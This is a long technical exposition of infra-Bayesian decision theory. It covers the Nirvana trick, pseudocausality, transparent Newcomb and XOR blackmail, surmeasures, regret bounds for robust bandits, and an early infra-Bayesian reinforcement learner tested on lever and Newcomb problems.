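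An infinite reward makes this model useless, because every policy is certain to reach Nirvana. With a reward of 1 per step, Nirvana after time n adds only about γⁿ. For a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is about 0.35 at n = 10 and 0.005 at n = 50. Murphy can make the bonus negligible by delaying Nirvana, so the agent's policy still matters.

A bounded, discounted reward also keeps the utility function continuous, so histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. With a reward of 1 per step, a difference that begins at step t can change the total by at most γᵗ. Under infinite Nirvana, two histories can agree for a million steps and then differ infinitely in value. Wyeth and Hutter require continuity to guarantee that a best policy exists. Their counterexample resembles the earlier one in which the agent always does better to delay two-boxing by another round. Kosoy and Appel's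 proof that a best policy exists still holds under infinite Nirvana, but only because Murphy ignores the possibilities that include Nirvana.

Kosoy and Appel developed the infinite version first because they wanted to reproduce updateless decision theory for as many problems as possible. They already considered the bounded version mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory, and Appel has since argued for it. Its drawback is that the reward must exceed a threshold. The bounded version can fail when the agent would expose a false prediction only in unlikely circumstances or far in the future, as with the desert driver who is right 99 per cent of the time.

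The bounded version still seems the better default. A designer who knows a problem well enough to write it down can usually estimate p, t and the damage from a false prediction, and then check whether the reward is large enough. With an infinite reward, if the designer mistakenly leaves Murphy no way to avoid Nirvana, the reward outweighs everything else the agent values. If the bounded reward is too small, a designer can leave Nirvana out and specify the belief function directly, though the model is then no longer a set of ordinary environments.

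## Predictors whose mistakes the agent can never expose

A reward for Nirvana, however large, doesn't help if the agent has no chance of reaching Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel's example is *transparent Newcomb*. One box always holds $1. The predictor, Omega, puts $100 in a second, transparent box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees whether the second box is full before it chooses.

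A policy has to give two actions here, one for when the transparent box is full and one for when it is empty. With a perfect predictor, an agent that takes only that box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty gets $100. An agent that always takes both finds the transparent box empty and gets $1.

### An empty box that refutes nothing

Suppose the agent would take only one box if it saw that box full, but the environment has the policy "always take both" written into it. Omega therefore leaves the box empty. The agent takes both boxes, as it does whenever the box is empty, and gets $1. The written-in policy would also take both, so the agent never acts against the prediction and never reaches Nirvana. It could prove Omega wrong only by taking one box when that box is full, but because of Omega's mistake it never sees a full box.

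Murphy can therefore limit the good policy's value to $1. Always taking both is also worth $1, so the agent has no reason to choose the good policy, which would earn it $100.

This changes if Omega occasionally makes mistakes. Kosoy and Appel leave the error rate as an unspecified ε, but suppose it is 0.01. Utility is dollars divided by 101, so the most the agent can win has a utility of 1. If the written-in policy matches the agent's, taking one box when it is full has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01, or a utility of about 0.980. Always taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $101 + 0.99 × $1 = $2, or a utility of about 0.020.

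If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it now fills the box by accident 1 per cent of the time. The agent then takes the full box alone and goes to Nirvana.

| Agent's policy | "One if full, both if empty" written in | "Always both" written in | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, infinite Nirvana | 0.980 | ∞ | 0.980 |
| Always both, infinite Nirvana | ∞ | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| One if full, Nirvana worth 1 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
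| Always both, Nirvana worth 1 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The other two policies that a designer could write in don't lower any of these minimums.

Infinite Nirvana gives the right answer, but if Nirvana is worth 1, the two sums are exactly equal, because Nirvana is then worth the same as the $101 that an agent gets by taking both boxes when one is full by accident. Any value above 1 would break the tie. However, by the threshold in the previous section, Murphy would still gain from the false prediction until Nirvana was worth about 97.

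### Pseudocausal and acausal problems

Kosoy and Appel call a problem *pseudocausal* if the agent always has some chance of exposing a false prediction that affects it. The exact condition uses the belief function, written Θ, where Θ(π) is the set of distributions it lists for the policy π. For any two policies π and π′, and any distribution m in Θ(π):

if π′ could produce every history that has positive probability under m, then m is also in Θ(π′)

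Here m describes what happens when the environment predicts π. If the agent follows π′ instead but does nothing that m rules out, nobody can tell that the prediction was false. The condition requires that m could also have come about if the environment had correctly predicted π′. Appel has described this as a kind of fairness, in which what happens to the agent does not depend on what it would do in situations of probability zero.

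Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor breaks the condition. Let m be the certainty that the box is empty and the agent takes both. This distribution belongs to "always both", and an agent that takes one box only when it is full could produce it as well. But a correct prediction of that second agent fills the box, so m isn't in its set. A problem that breaks the condition is *acausal*. (Kosoy and Appel also use "acausal" for the wider class that includes pseudocausal problems.)

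Most of the standard problems are pseudocausal. In Newcomb's original problem, the agent always gets to choose, so it always exposes a false forecast. The same is true in Death in Damascus, where the agent exposes a false forecast by going to the city that Death didn't expect. In counterfactual mugging, the agent exposes a false forecast whenever the coin lands tails and Omega asks it for $100.

The problem of the termites and the blackmailer's letter is called *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refusal, an agent that would pay receives the letter only when it has termites, so it has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the error. The chance is 90 per cent for the opposite error, when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment.

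Parfit's hitchhiker becomes acausal if the driver never makes a mistake. If the driver wrongly expects an agent to refuse to pay, the agent dies in the desert without a chance to pay.

Perfect predictors don't always cause difficulty, however. Kosoy and Appel trace the difficulty to problems where the agent has to make a good situation slightly worse for it to arise at all, as when it leaves $1 behind so that it will find $100. A false prediction then keeps the agent out of that situation, so it can't prove the predictor wrong. If the agent instead makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, a false prediction puts the agent in that situation, where it can prove the predictor wrong.

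For example, a blackmailer who is never wrong might threaten only people who would give in. If the written-in policy is to give in, the agent receives the threat, and if it then refuses, it goes to Nirvana. The opposite error, sparing someone who would have given in, can never be exposed, so this problem strictly fails the condition too. But being spared is good for the agent, so Murphy gains nothing from that error and the agent still chooses to refuse. The formal condition doesn't depend on utilities, so it excludes some problems that the Nirvana trick gets right.

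### How much exposure a finite reward needs

If Nirvana is finite, "some chance" of exposure is too weak a requirement. Appel later replaced it with a condition that weighs the chance of exposure against the effect of the mistake. Let m be a distribution the environment may produce when it predicts π, while the agent really follows π′. Let d be the distance from m to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′), where distance means the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The condition is

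P(the agent acts against the prediction) ≥ x · d

for every such m and every pair of policies. If it holds, and Nirvana is worth 1, Murphy gains nothing from false predictions under any utility function that runs from 0 to x. Equivalently, if ordinary utilities run from 0 to 1, a Nirvana worth 1/x is always large enough.

Applying this to the standard problems gives the following figures:

| Problem | Lowest chance of exposing a harmful or harmless error | Nirvana that is always large enough |
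|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1 | 1 |
| Death in Damascus, with no coin for sale | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 0.5 | 2 |
| XOR blackmail, termites at 10 per cent | 0.1 | 10 |
| Transparent Newcomb, errors at 1 per cent | 0.01 | 99 |
| Transparent Newcomb, no errors | 0 | None |

In transparent Newcomb, for instance, a false prediction changes the box's contents so often that d is 0.99, so x is 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. These rewards are large enough for every possible utility function, so a particular problem may need less. With the dollar losses given earlier, XOR blackmail needs far less.

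Appel uses an example from Egyptian myth to illustrate how the condition can fail. An agent has died, and the god Anubis will either admit it to the afterlife or feed it to the monster Ammit. He decides by predicting what the agent would do in a situation that has only a tiny chance of arising in the afterlife. If he predicts wrongly, the agent may lose everything, and a tiny chance of Nirvana does little to make up for that. The condition can still hold if Anubis gives the prediction little weight, or if the agent cares much less about the afterlife than about Nirvana.

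### Forcing the agent to explore

One repair for perfect predictors is to make the agent sometimes do the opposite of what it intends. Kosoy and Appel describe a version in which Omega predicts the agent's intention and also foresees when this will happen:

1. The agent forms an intention for each state of the box. The environment has a prediction of those intentions written into it.
2. A coin with a small chance of landing on "explore" decides whether the agent will carry out its intention or reverse it.
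3. Omega fills the box if, given the predicted intention and the coin, it expects the agent to take only the full box.
4. The agent sees the box. If its intention at that moment differs from the predicted one, it goes to Nirvana, whatever the coin makes it do.

Suppose an agent intends to take only one box if it is full, but the environment's prediction is that it intends to take both. When the coin lands on "explore", Omega expects the agent to reverse the predicted intention and take one box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the $100 and intends to take only that. The coin makes it reach for both boxes, but its intention has already contradicted the prediction.

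With a 1 per cent chance of exploring, the good policy earns $99 on average. It earns $100 in 99 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, when Omega leaves the box empty and exploration makes the agent leave the $1 it intended to take. An agent that always intends to take both earns 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99 on average. Infinite Nirvana rules out the false predictions, so the agent chooses the good policy. If Nirvana is worth only $101, the agent still chooses the good policy, but its worst case is just one cent better, at $2 against $1.99.

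The repair costs the agent $1 on average in this example, but the loss from exploring could be much larger where a single wrong action does serious damage. The repair also solves a slightly different problem from the original, since the agent no longer controls all of its actions and Omega has to respond to the coin in just the right way.

### Outcomes with no probability that remain possible

Kosoy and Appel's other repair lets the agent act as it intends and changes how the model represents probability zero. With "always both" written in, an agent that would take one full box has some chance of Nirvana whenever Omega's error rate is above zero, however small, so its expected reward is infinite. If the error rate is exactly zero, the expected reward drops to $1.

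Adding the limiting case to the model doesn't help. Kosoy and Appel consider a predictor whose error rate could be anything above zero and up to 0.01. If the designer adds the limit of these environments to the set, it then includes an environment in which Omega falsely expects "always both" and never errs, so the good policy is worth only $1 again. If she instead removes every distribution that contains Nirvana before taking limits, the good policy keeps its $100, because the distributions with the false prediction still have some chance of Nirvana at that point and are removed. But the resulting belief function still isn't pseudocausal, so it doesn't correspond to any ordinary set of environments.

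A *surmeasure* keeps the lost information by pairing a measure with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. A Nirvana history with positive probability must be labelled "possible". One with probability zero may have either label. If it is labelled "possible", Kosoy and Appel write its probability as 0⁺, a quantity greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They stipulate that even a 0⁺ chance of Nirvana has infinite value.

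With "always both" written in, an agent that would take one full box now finds an empty box with probability 1, and finds a full one and reaches Nirvana with probability 0⁺. Murphy avoids this environment and has to predict the agent correctly. The good policy is worth $100, and always taking both is worth $1.

Surmeasures need a new measure of distance because the 0⁺ would disappear in limits under the ordinary one. Kosoy and Appel define the distance between two surmeasures as the larger of the ordinary distance and γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under only one of them. If γ is 0.9 and t is 2, the distance is at least 0.81, however close the probabilities are. A sequence of environments that all allow Nirvana at a given point therefore can't converge to one that forbids it there. They prove that adding all the limits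 under this distance produces exactly the surmeasures.

This repair works only with an infinite reward. A 0⁺ chance of a finite reward adds less than any positive amount of utility, so it would not deter Murphy.

### Removing Nirvana and putting it back

The belief function for perfect transparent Newcomb is easy to write without Nirvana, exploration or surmeasures:

| Agent's policy | What happens | Payoff |
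|---|---|---|
| Always one | The box is full and the agent takes it | $100 |
| One if full, both if empty | The box is full and the agent takes it | $100 |
| Both if full, one if empty | The box is empty and the agent takes it | $0 |
| Always both | The box is empty and the agent takes both | $1 |

The agent picks either of the first two policies and gets $100. False predictions don't appear in the table, so they need no utility. The table gives the consequences of whole policies, which include what the agent would do with a box it never sees. It doesn't describe an environment that responds to one action at a time.

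Kosoy and Appel's translation theorems connect the two kinds of model. The translation from a pseudocausal belief function to environments starts with a distribution that the function allows for one policy, then lets an agent with another policy act in the same histories. A history ends in Nirvana as soon as the agent's action differs from the one in the history. In Newcomb's original problem, a two-boxer differs at once from the history in which a one-boxer gets the million, so that history ends in Nirvana and the infinite entry returns to the payoff table. Removing every distribution with a positive chance of Nirvana then gives back the original belief function.

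In perfect transparent Newcomb, the same procedure brings back the bad outcome. The history with an empty box belongs to the policy "always both". An agent that would take only one box if it were full never departs from that policy in that history, so it gets $1 and no Nirvana. The second translation theorem therefore uses surmeasures for acausal belief functions. The procedure then also gives a 0⁺ chance to the Nirvana histories that would otherwise have probability zero. As before, removing everything that makes Nirvana possible restores the original belief function.

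Removing infinite Nirvana from a set of environments and then putting it back may produce a different set. Kosoy and Appel prove that two hypotheses give every policy the same worst case under every utility function if and only if they are identical once Nirvana is removed, so the difference can't affect the agent's choice. They add that a Nirvana with a reward of 1 per step makes the translation exact in both directions.

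Some differences between sets of environments come only from redundant members. Suppose one environment always shows a red light and another always shows a green one. A third, the "chameleon," shows red if the agent presses the left button and green if it presses the right. It behaves like the first environment for an agent that presses left and like the second for one that presses right. Adding it to a set that contains the other two gives Murphy no new options. The belief function stays the same, and no policy could reveal whether the designer had included the chameleon.

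The choice of form therefore depends on what a designer wants to keep:

| Form | Perfect transparent Newcomb | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with Nirvana | The good and bad policies tie | Acausal problems |
| Environments with Nirvana and forced exploration | Right policy, for $99 on average | The agent's full control of its actions |
| Environments with surmeasures | Right policy | Ordinary probabilities and a finite Nirvana |
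| Belief function without Nirvana | Right policy | In acausal problems, any equivalent set of ordinary environments |

One can drop Nirvana and keep the rest of the theory, since Kosoy and Appel's update and their proof of dynamic consistency cover belief functions of all these kinds. The belief function is the simplest choice for someone who only wants to find the best policy in a known problem. Surmeasures seem worth their extra complexity only to someone who insists on having environments.

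### Statistics or logic

One reader of Kosoy's AXRP interview thought the theory's trouble with transparent Newcomb was a sign of a deeper limit. He argued that if the theory naturally handles only pseudocausal problems, it captures the statistics of an environment rather than its internal workings. He expected a proper solution to need a theory of uncertainty about logical facts, such as what Omega's program outputs when run on a description of the agent.

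Kosoy replied that the structure of the agent's hypotheses mirrors the structure of these problems. An agent that treated its environment as a black box would have to find good behaviour by trial and error. She expects an infra-Bayesian agent to need much less experience, with the amount proportional to the problem's actual complexity.

The reader accepted that the theory does more than collect samples, but he didn't think this answered his objection. He thought the need for special repairs suggested that the agent looks for actions that do well across a probability distribution, when it should ask what logically causes a program like itself to succeed. Kosoy agreed that this was partly true. An agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn, and she doesn't think a theory should give it a finished system of logical relationships. She has also said that she leans towards not expecting agents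 to succeed in transparent Newcomb without noise, though she calls the matter debatable.

That position is easier to accept because a predictor with no chance of error is an idealisation, and any chance of error makes the problem pseudocausal. But this helps the infinite version of the trick much more than the bounded one, because an error rate of one in a million raises the Nirvana value that is always large enough from 99 to 999,999.

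How agents learn also supports Kosoy's position. An agent that always takes both boxes from a perfect predictor sees only empty boxes, and it would see the same if nobody ever filled them. Its experience gives it no reason to suspect that a different policy would earn $100. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* studies repeated versions of these problems. Gelb's overview, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, names pseudocausality as the condition in the theorem that relates success in the agent's model to success in the problem itself.

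## Learning such problems by repetition

A designer who writes a correct model of the predictor into an agent has already done the hard part. An agent without that model starts with many hypotheses. In some, a predictor determines what is in the opaque box, and in others a coin toss does. The agent can learn enough about which hypothesis is true to choose well only by facing the problem many times.

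### Regret and learnability

Learning theorists measure an agent's success by its *regret*, which in the classical theory is the gap between the expected utility of the agent's policy and that of the best policy for the true environment. A class of environments is *learnable* if one can choose a policy for each discount factor γ so that, in every environment in the class, the regret tends to zero as γ approaches one. When γ is close to one, a long period of exploration lowers the agent's expected utility only slightly.

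Some classes are not learnable. In an example from *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, going left on the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. A second environment swaps the two. If heaven is worth 1, hell is worth 0 and the agent goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1 for every γ. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that neither the classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what to do about such traps, the most obvious of which is death. The results in this section are about agents that can recover from their mistakes.

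An infra-Bayesian hypothesis permits many environments, so it has no single best policy to compare the agent with. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare the agent with what the hypothesis guarantees. For a hypothesis M and T rounds, the regret is

max over θ of [T · V(M) − E_θ(total reward)]

where θ ranges over the environments that M permits, and V(M) is the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under M. The environment may change from round to round and react to what the agent has done, provided that M permits each change.

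In the earlier experiment with levers that pay with probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, V(M) is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the second lever therefore never has positive regret, even when the first lever would have paid more. Appel and Kosoy do not use the best action in hindsight as the benchmark because, in some problems with many steps per round, an agent's shortfall against it must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

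Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent needs low regret on all of them, so the guaranteed value is a harder target than it may look. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that the first lever always pays with a probability of at least 0.6. If that lever really pays with probability 0.7, both hypotheses are true, and the agent has to earn about 0.6 per pull. It can do so by pulling the first lever and switching to the second for good only if the first lever's average payoff falls clearly below 0.6.

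### Learning without identifying the truth

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) studies lever problems of this kind, in which each lever has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. For a large class of these problems, an agent can keep its total regret over T rounds proportional to √T. Over a hundred times as many rounds, total regret then grows only tenfold, so the average regret per round falls to a tenth.

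That result did not include a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, provide one for a special case, where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the lever to the average outcome. Murphy can choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. A simpler version of their learner works in blocks of n rounds:

1. Keep a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each lever. The guess starts out very small.
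2. If the guess allows no outcome at all for some lever, pull that lever for the whole block.
3. Otherwise, pull the lever with the best worst case according to the guess.
4. Average the outcomes of the block. If the average lies outside the guess, enlarge the guess to include it.

Because the guess starts small, it leaves out many of Murphy's options, so the worst cases look better than they are. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what happens within it. If a lever does worse than the agent expected, that outcome enlarges the guess. If Murphy never uses some option, the agent never learns about it but loses nothing. With blocks of T^(2/3) rounds, the regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and the full algorithm improves this to roughly √T. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so fast exact solutions to them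 are very unlikely to exist.

An agent can also put ordinary probabilities on its hypotheses and minimise its average regret. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, the policy that does this best will learn the class, provided every hypothesis has a positive probability. This is true of classical environments and of hypotheses built from credal sets. When a reader asked how an agent could justify probabilities over hypotheses that don't include the full truth, Kosoy answered that the class probably contains a coarse but true description of the world, and the probabilities are about which description that is. The probabilities also let the agent accept more regret on complicated hypotheses, which take longer to learn.

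Low regret on a class of environments does not guarantee low regret outside it. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, one of two actions always has a higher loss than the other. A policy takes the worse action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, then takes the better action forever. If the observations are random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the policy takes the worse action only twice on average, so its regret is tiny. But if the observations always alternate, it takes the worse action forever.

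A set-valued hypothesis can close this gap. The hypothesis that the observations could be anything permits the alternating environment, and the cheap action guarantees a low cost under it. If the class includes this hypothesis, an agent with low regret on it has to take the cheap action nearly all the time. But someone still has to include a hypothesis that is both true and informative. The essay also concludes that the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian learners are pretty weak.

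### Missing probability as the best outcome

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* outlines Brittany Gelb's formalisation of Newcomb-like problems. With this formalisation, we can ask whether an agent can learn such problems. The agent tries to keep its *loss* low, where loss ranges from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst.

A *contribution* is an assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than one. A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution, which gives everything a probability of zero. The set must also be downward closed, so that if it contains a contribution, it contains every smaller one too. The expected loss under a supracontribution Θ is

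E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) · L(x)

Murphy chooses the contribution θ with the highest expected loss, and the agent chooses the policy for which this maximum is lowest.

A contribution is mathematically the same kind of object as a semimeasure, and in both cases the formula leaves the missing probability out of the sum. The effect is the opposite of the one in AIXI, however, because Gelb's sum adds up losses and AIXI's adds up rewards. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to an outcome with a loss of 0.4, which is the same as a reward of 0.6, and leaves the other 0.5 unassigned:

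| Reading of the missing 0.5 | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: it adds no loss | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Death with rewards from 0 to 1: it adds no reward | 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.7 |

Zero is the best possible loss but the worst possible reward, so the missing half counts as the best possible outcome in the first row and the worst in the second.

AIXI with negative rewards also treats missing probability as the best outcome, so it seeks death. Missing probability would likewise benefit Gelb's agent by lowering its expected loss, but Murphy avoids it whenever another choice does the agent more harm. In Gelb's model, missing probability represents a logical contradiction, which occurs when the agent acts against a prediction that the model assumes to be correct. The model uses the form of infra-Bayesianism that has no Nirvana state.

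### XOR blackmail in full

A *POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process) is a model in which the world moves between hidden states in response to the agent's actions. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. In Gelb's *supra-POMDPs*, each pair of state and action determines a supracontribution over next states, and Murphy chooses a contribution from it.

Her version of XOR blackmail has termites with a probability of 1 per cent. They cost $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. The loss is 1 for losing the million, 0.001 for paying the blackmailer, and 0 for losing nothing. A round goes as follows:

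1. The state records the policy that the blackmailer predicts and everything the agent has observed in the round. At the start, Murphy may choose either prediction, "pay" or "refuse".
2. If the prediction is "pay", the agent gets a letter with probability 0.99, when there are no termites. If it is "refuse", the agent gets a letter with probability 0.01, when there are termites.
3. If a letter arrives and the agent acts as predicted, it loses $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 to the termites after refusing.
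4. If a letter arrives and the agent acts against the prediction, the model returns only the zero contribution, and the probability of that branch disappears.
5. If no letter arrives, both policies are consistent with the prediction. The agent loses $1,000,000 if the prediction was "pay" and nothing if it was "refuse".
6. The round ends, and Murphy chooses a new prediction for the next one.

| Agent's policy | Loss if "pay" is predicted | Loss if "refuse" is predicted | Highest |
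|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 | 0, with 0.01 missing | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01, with 0.99 missing | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent refuses, which is also the best policy in the original problem. The highest losses in the table are those of the two policies when the blackmailer predicts them correctly.

If the missing probability counted as the worst outcome instead, as it does when death has zero reward, the agent would pay. Refusing when the prediction is "pay" would have a loss of 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and Murphy would choose that prediction. Paying would still lose at most 0.01099.

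### Repetition in place of a larger reward

Transparent Newcomb with an imperfect predictor shows what repetition adds. In Gelb's version, the boxes can hold $1,000 and $1,000,000, and Omega has a small chance ε of filling the second box by mistake. The loss runs from 0 for receiving $1,001,000 to 1 for receiving nothing, so it is about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and about 0.999 for $1,000.

Suppose ε is 0.01, the agent would take only the full box, and Murphy predicts that it always takes both. With probability 0.99, the agent sees an empty box and gets $1,000. With probability 0.01, it sees a full box and contradicts the prediction, and that 0.01 of probability disappears. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. Always taking both boxes has the same expected loss, so in a single round the agent has no reason to choose the better policy. The bounded version of the Nirvana trick led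 to the same tie.

Over n rounds, the loss of a complete history is the average of its losses per round. If the agent contradicts a prediction in any round, the whole history disappears, including the losses from earlier rounds. If Murphy makes the false prediction in m rounds, only 0.99^m of the probability remains. Gelb shows that the better policy's loss approaches 0.001 as the number of rounds grows. With Murphy choosing the most harmful m, the average losses are:

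| Rounds | Take one box if it is full, both otherwise | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Over 1,000 rounds, Murphy's best strategy is to make the false prediction about 99 times and predict correctly in the rest. Over 100,000 rounds, even one false prediction loses Murphy more than it gains. Repetition therefore deters false predictions, as a large Nirvana reward did in the single-round problem, because the agent gets many chances to expose the same mistake.

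### When good play in the model is good play in the problem

Gelb's theorem applies to every repeated problem of this kind that satisfies a version of pseudocausality. Let ν be the original problem and M_ν its supra-POMDP. As γ approaches one, the lowest expected loss in M_ν approaches the lowest expected loss in ν. If a family of policies, one for each γ, becomes optimal in M_ν in this limit, it also becomes optimal in ν.

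Gelb's condition is that ν has an optimal policy π* such that every suboptimal policy can produce a history inconsistent with π*. This is more lenient than Kosoy and Appel's condition because it takes account of which policies are best. For example, a blackmailer who is never wrong and threatens only people who would give in fails their condition but satisfies Gelb's.

The loss in M_ν is never below the loss in ν, because Murphy can always predict the agent correctly. To prove that Murphy's advantage vanishes as γ approaches one, suppose the agent plays π* in every round. By pseudocausality, any false prediction that raises its loss above the optimum also removes some probability. Let α be the largest share that can survive such a round. Murphy has only finitely many options that matter in a round, so α is below one. After m harmful predictions, at most α^m of the probability is left. When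 γ is close to one, a few harmful predictions affect only a negligible part of the long future, and many would leave almost no probability to contribute to the loss.

In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the condition fails and repetition doesn't help, because a false prediction can keep the box empty in every round. On a scale where $1,000,000 is the best result, Gelb calculates a worst-case loss of 0.999 both for taking one box only if it is full and for always taking both. The first policy would have a loss of 0 in the original problem. An agent can therefore have no regret in the model even if it never gets the $1,000,000.

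The theorem also doesn't give the number of rounds the agent needs. With an error rate of one in a million, 37 per cent of the probability would remain after a million false predictions. Each round has to be a fresh copy of the same finite problem, so the theorem doesn't cover a predictor that fills today's box according to what the agent will do next week.

Finally, the theorem is about optimal policies for a model the agent already has. Applying it to learning also requires low regret. If M_ν is true and among the agent's hypotheses, an agent whose regret on M_ν tends to zero must come to play optimally in ν. In the repeated version of Newcomb's original problem, it must end up one-boxing. This still requires a learnable class that contains M_ν, which the theorem doesn't provide.

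### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state, so nothing the agent does in one round changes the next.

The program stores the agent's beliefs as a set of a-measures and a world model that specifies how to calculate probabilities. The full set is infinite, but the program keeps only its corner points because only they can determine a worst case. The update creates no new corners because it is linear. A designer can combine hypotheses with a weighted average, which represents ordinary probability, or a union, which represents Knightian uncertainty. For lever problems, the history reduces to the number of pulls and rewards for each lever. In each round, the program calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, acts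 on the best one, and updates.

As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure, so that Murphy had nothing to choose. The agent's choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-lever environments.

The main learning test is the earlier simulation of safe and risky worlds, where the better lever has a trap in the risky ones. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which lever is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents, one that always takes the action it currently thinks best and one that uses Thompson sampling.

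| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
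| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Extra exploration barely helped the agents with the wrong prior. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which an agent loses 9.6 on average each time it pulls the trapped lever. If so, in a typical run the misinformed Bayesian pulled the trapped lever more than 60 times and the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once.

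The same arithmetic implies that in safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse lever about 99 times out of 100. It learned which lever paid more and then avoided it, because in a risky world that lever would be the trapped one. Regret here is the shortfall against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so this shortfall can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Measured instead against the 0.3 per pull that the worse lever guarantees in both kinds of world, the agent has almost no regret. A designer who wanted the agent to find out whether the world was safe would have to make "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses, and the agent would then have to risk some catastrophes to tell them apart.

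In the Newcomb experiment, the program passes both the agent's policy and its action to the environment, and the simulated predictor reads the policy directly. Because the model has a separate set of a-measures for each policy, it doesn't need Nirvana or missing probability, and it resembles a belief function more than a set of ordinary environments. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, including when the best policy is random.

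The agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so each policy has one expected reward. Murphy therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice between one-boxing and two-boxing, and any agent that compared whole policies by expected reward would make the same choice.

A test without states also leaves out problems where the agent sees something before it acts, such as a letter, a coin or a full box. In those problems, a false prediction can stay hidden, and the agent needs the constant b to keep to its original plan after an observation. Aryal and colleagues say that work on decisions with several steps is under way, and that large hypothesis classes and continuous states remain open problems. A direct test of learning would give the agent one hypothesis with a predictor and another in which a coin flip decides whether the box is full, then check whether the agent learns to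 one-box only when the predictor is real.

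## Models that describe the world from outside the agent

The models so far describe the world from the agent's side. They take an action or a policy as input and return what the agent will observe, so they need a result for every action, including one that contradicts a prediction already in the model. Nirvana is the result for such an action. Appel wanted to find out whether it is an arbitrary patch or follows from something more basic. He started with descriptions of the whole world, which include the agent's action, and derived the agent's-side models from them.

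### Supposing an action

A *third-person belief* describes the world, including what the agent does in it. A *first-person belief* takes an action or policy as input and gives what would follow from it. A third-person belief has no such input, so the agent can only suppose that it takes an action and update the belief on that supposition, as it would on an observation.

After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps the real utility of the histories it excludes in the constant b, because its original plan covered them too. But an agent that supposes it will go left has no reason to care what would have happened if it had gone right, so the histories it excludes need some other value. The simplest choices are the lowest possible utility, 0, and the highest, 1.

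Assigning a value of 0 to everything cut away gives bad results. Suppose one distribution in the agent's credal set gives an action a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, and the expected utility if the agent takes the action is 0.5 under both. With a value of 0, the totals are 0.1 and 0.4, so Murphy picks the distribution that gives the action the lower probability. With a value of 1, the totals are 0.9 and 0.6, so Murphy picks the distribution that gives it the higher probability, which is the better guide to the action's consequences.

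Suppose an agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.5. Its third-person belief is a credal set built from two distributions, one in which the agent certainly goes left and one in which it certainly goes right.

| Supposed action | World where the agent goes left | World where the agent goes right | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

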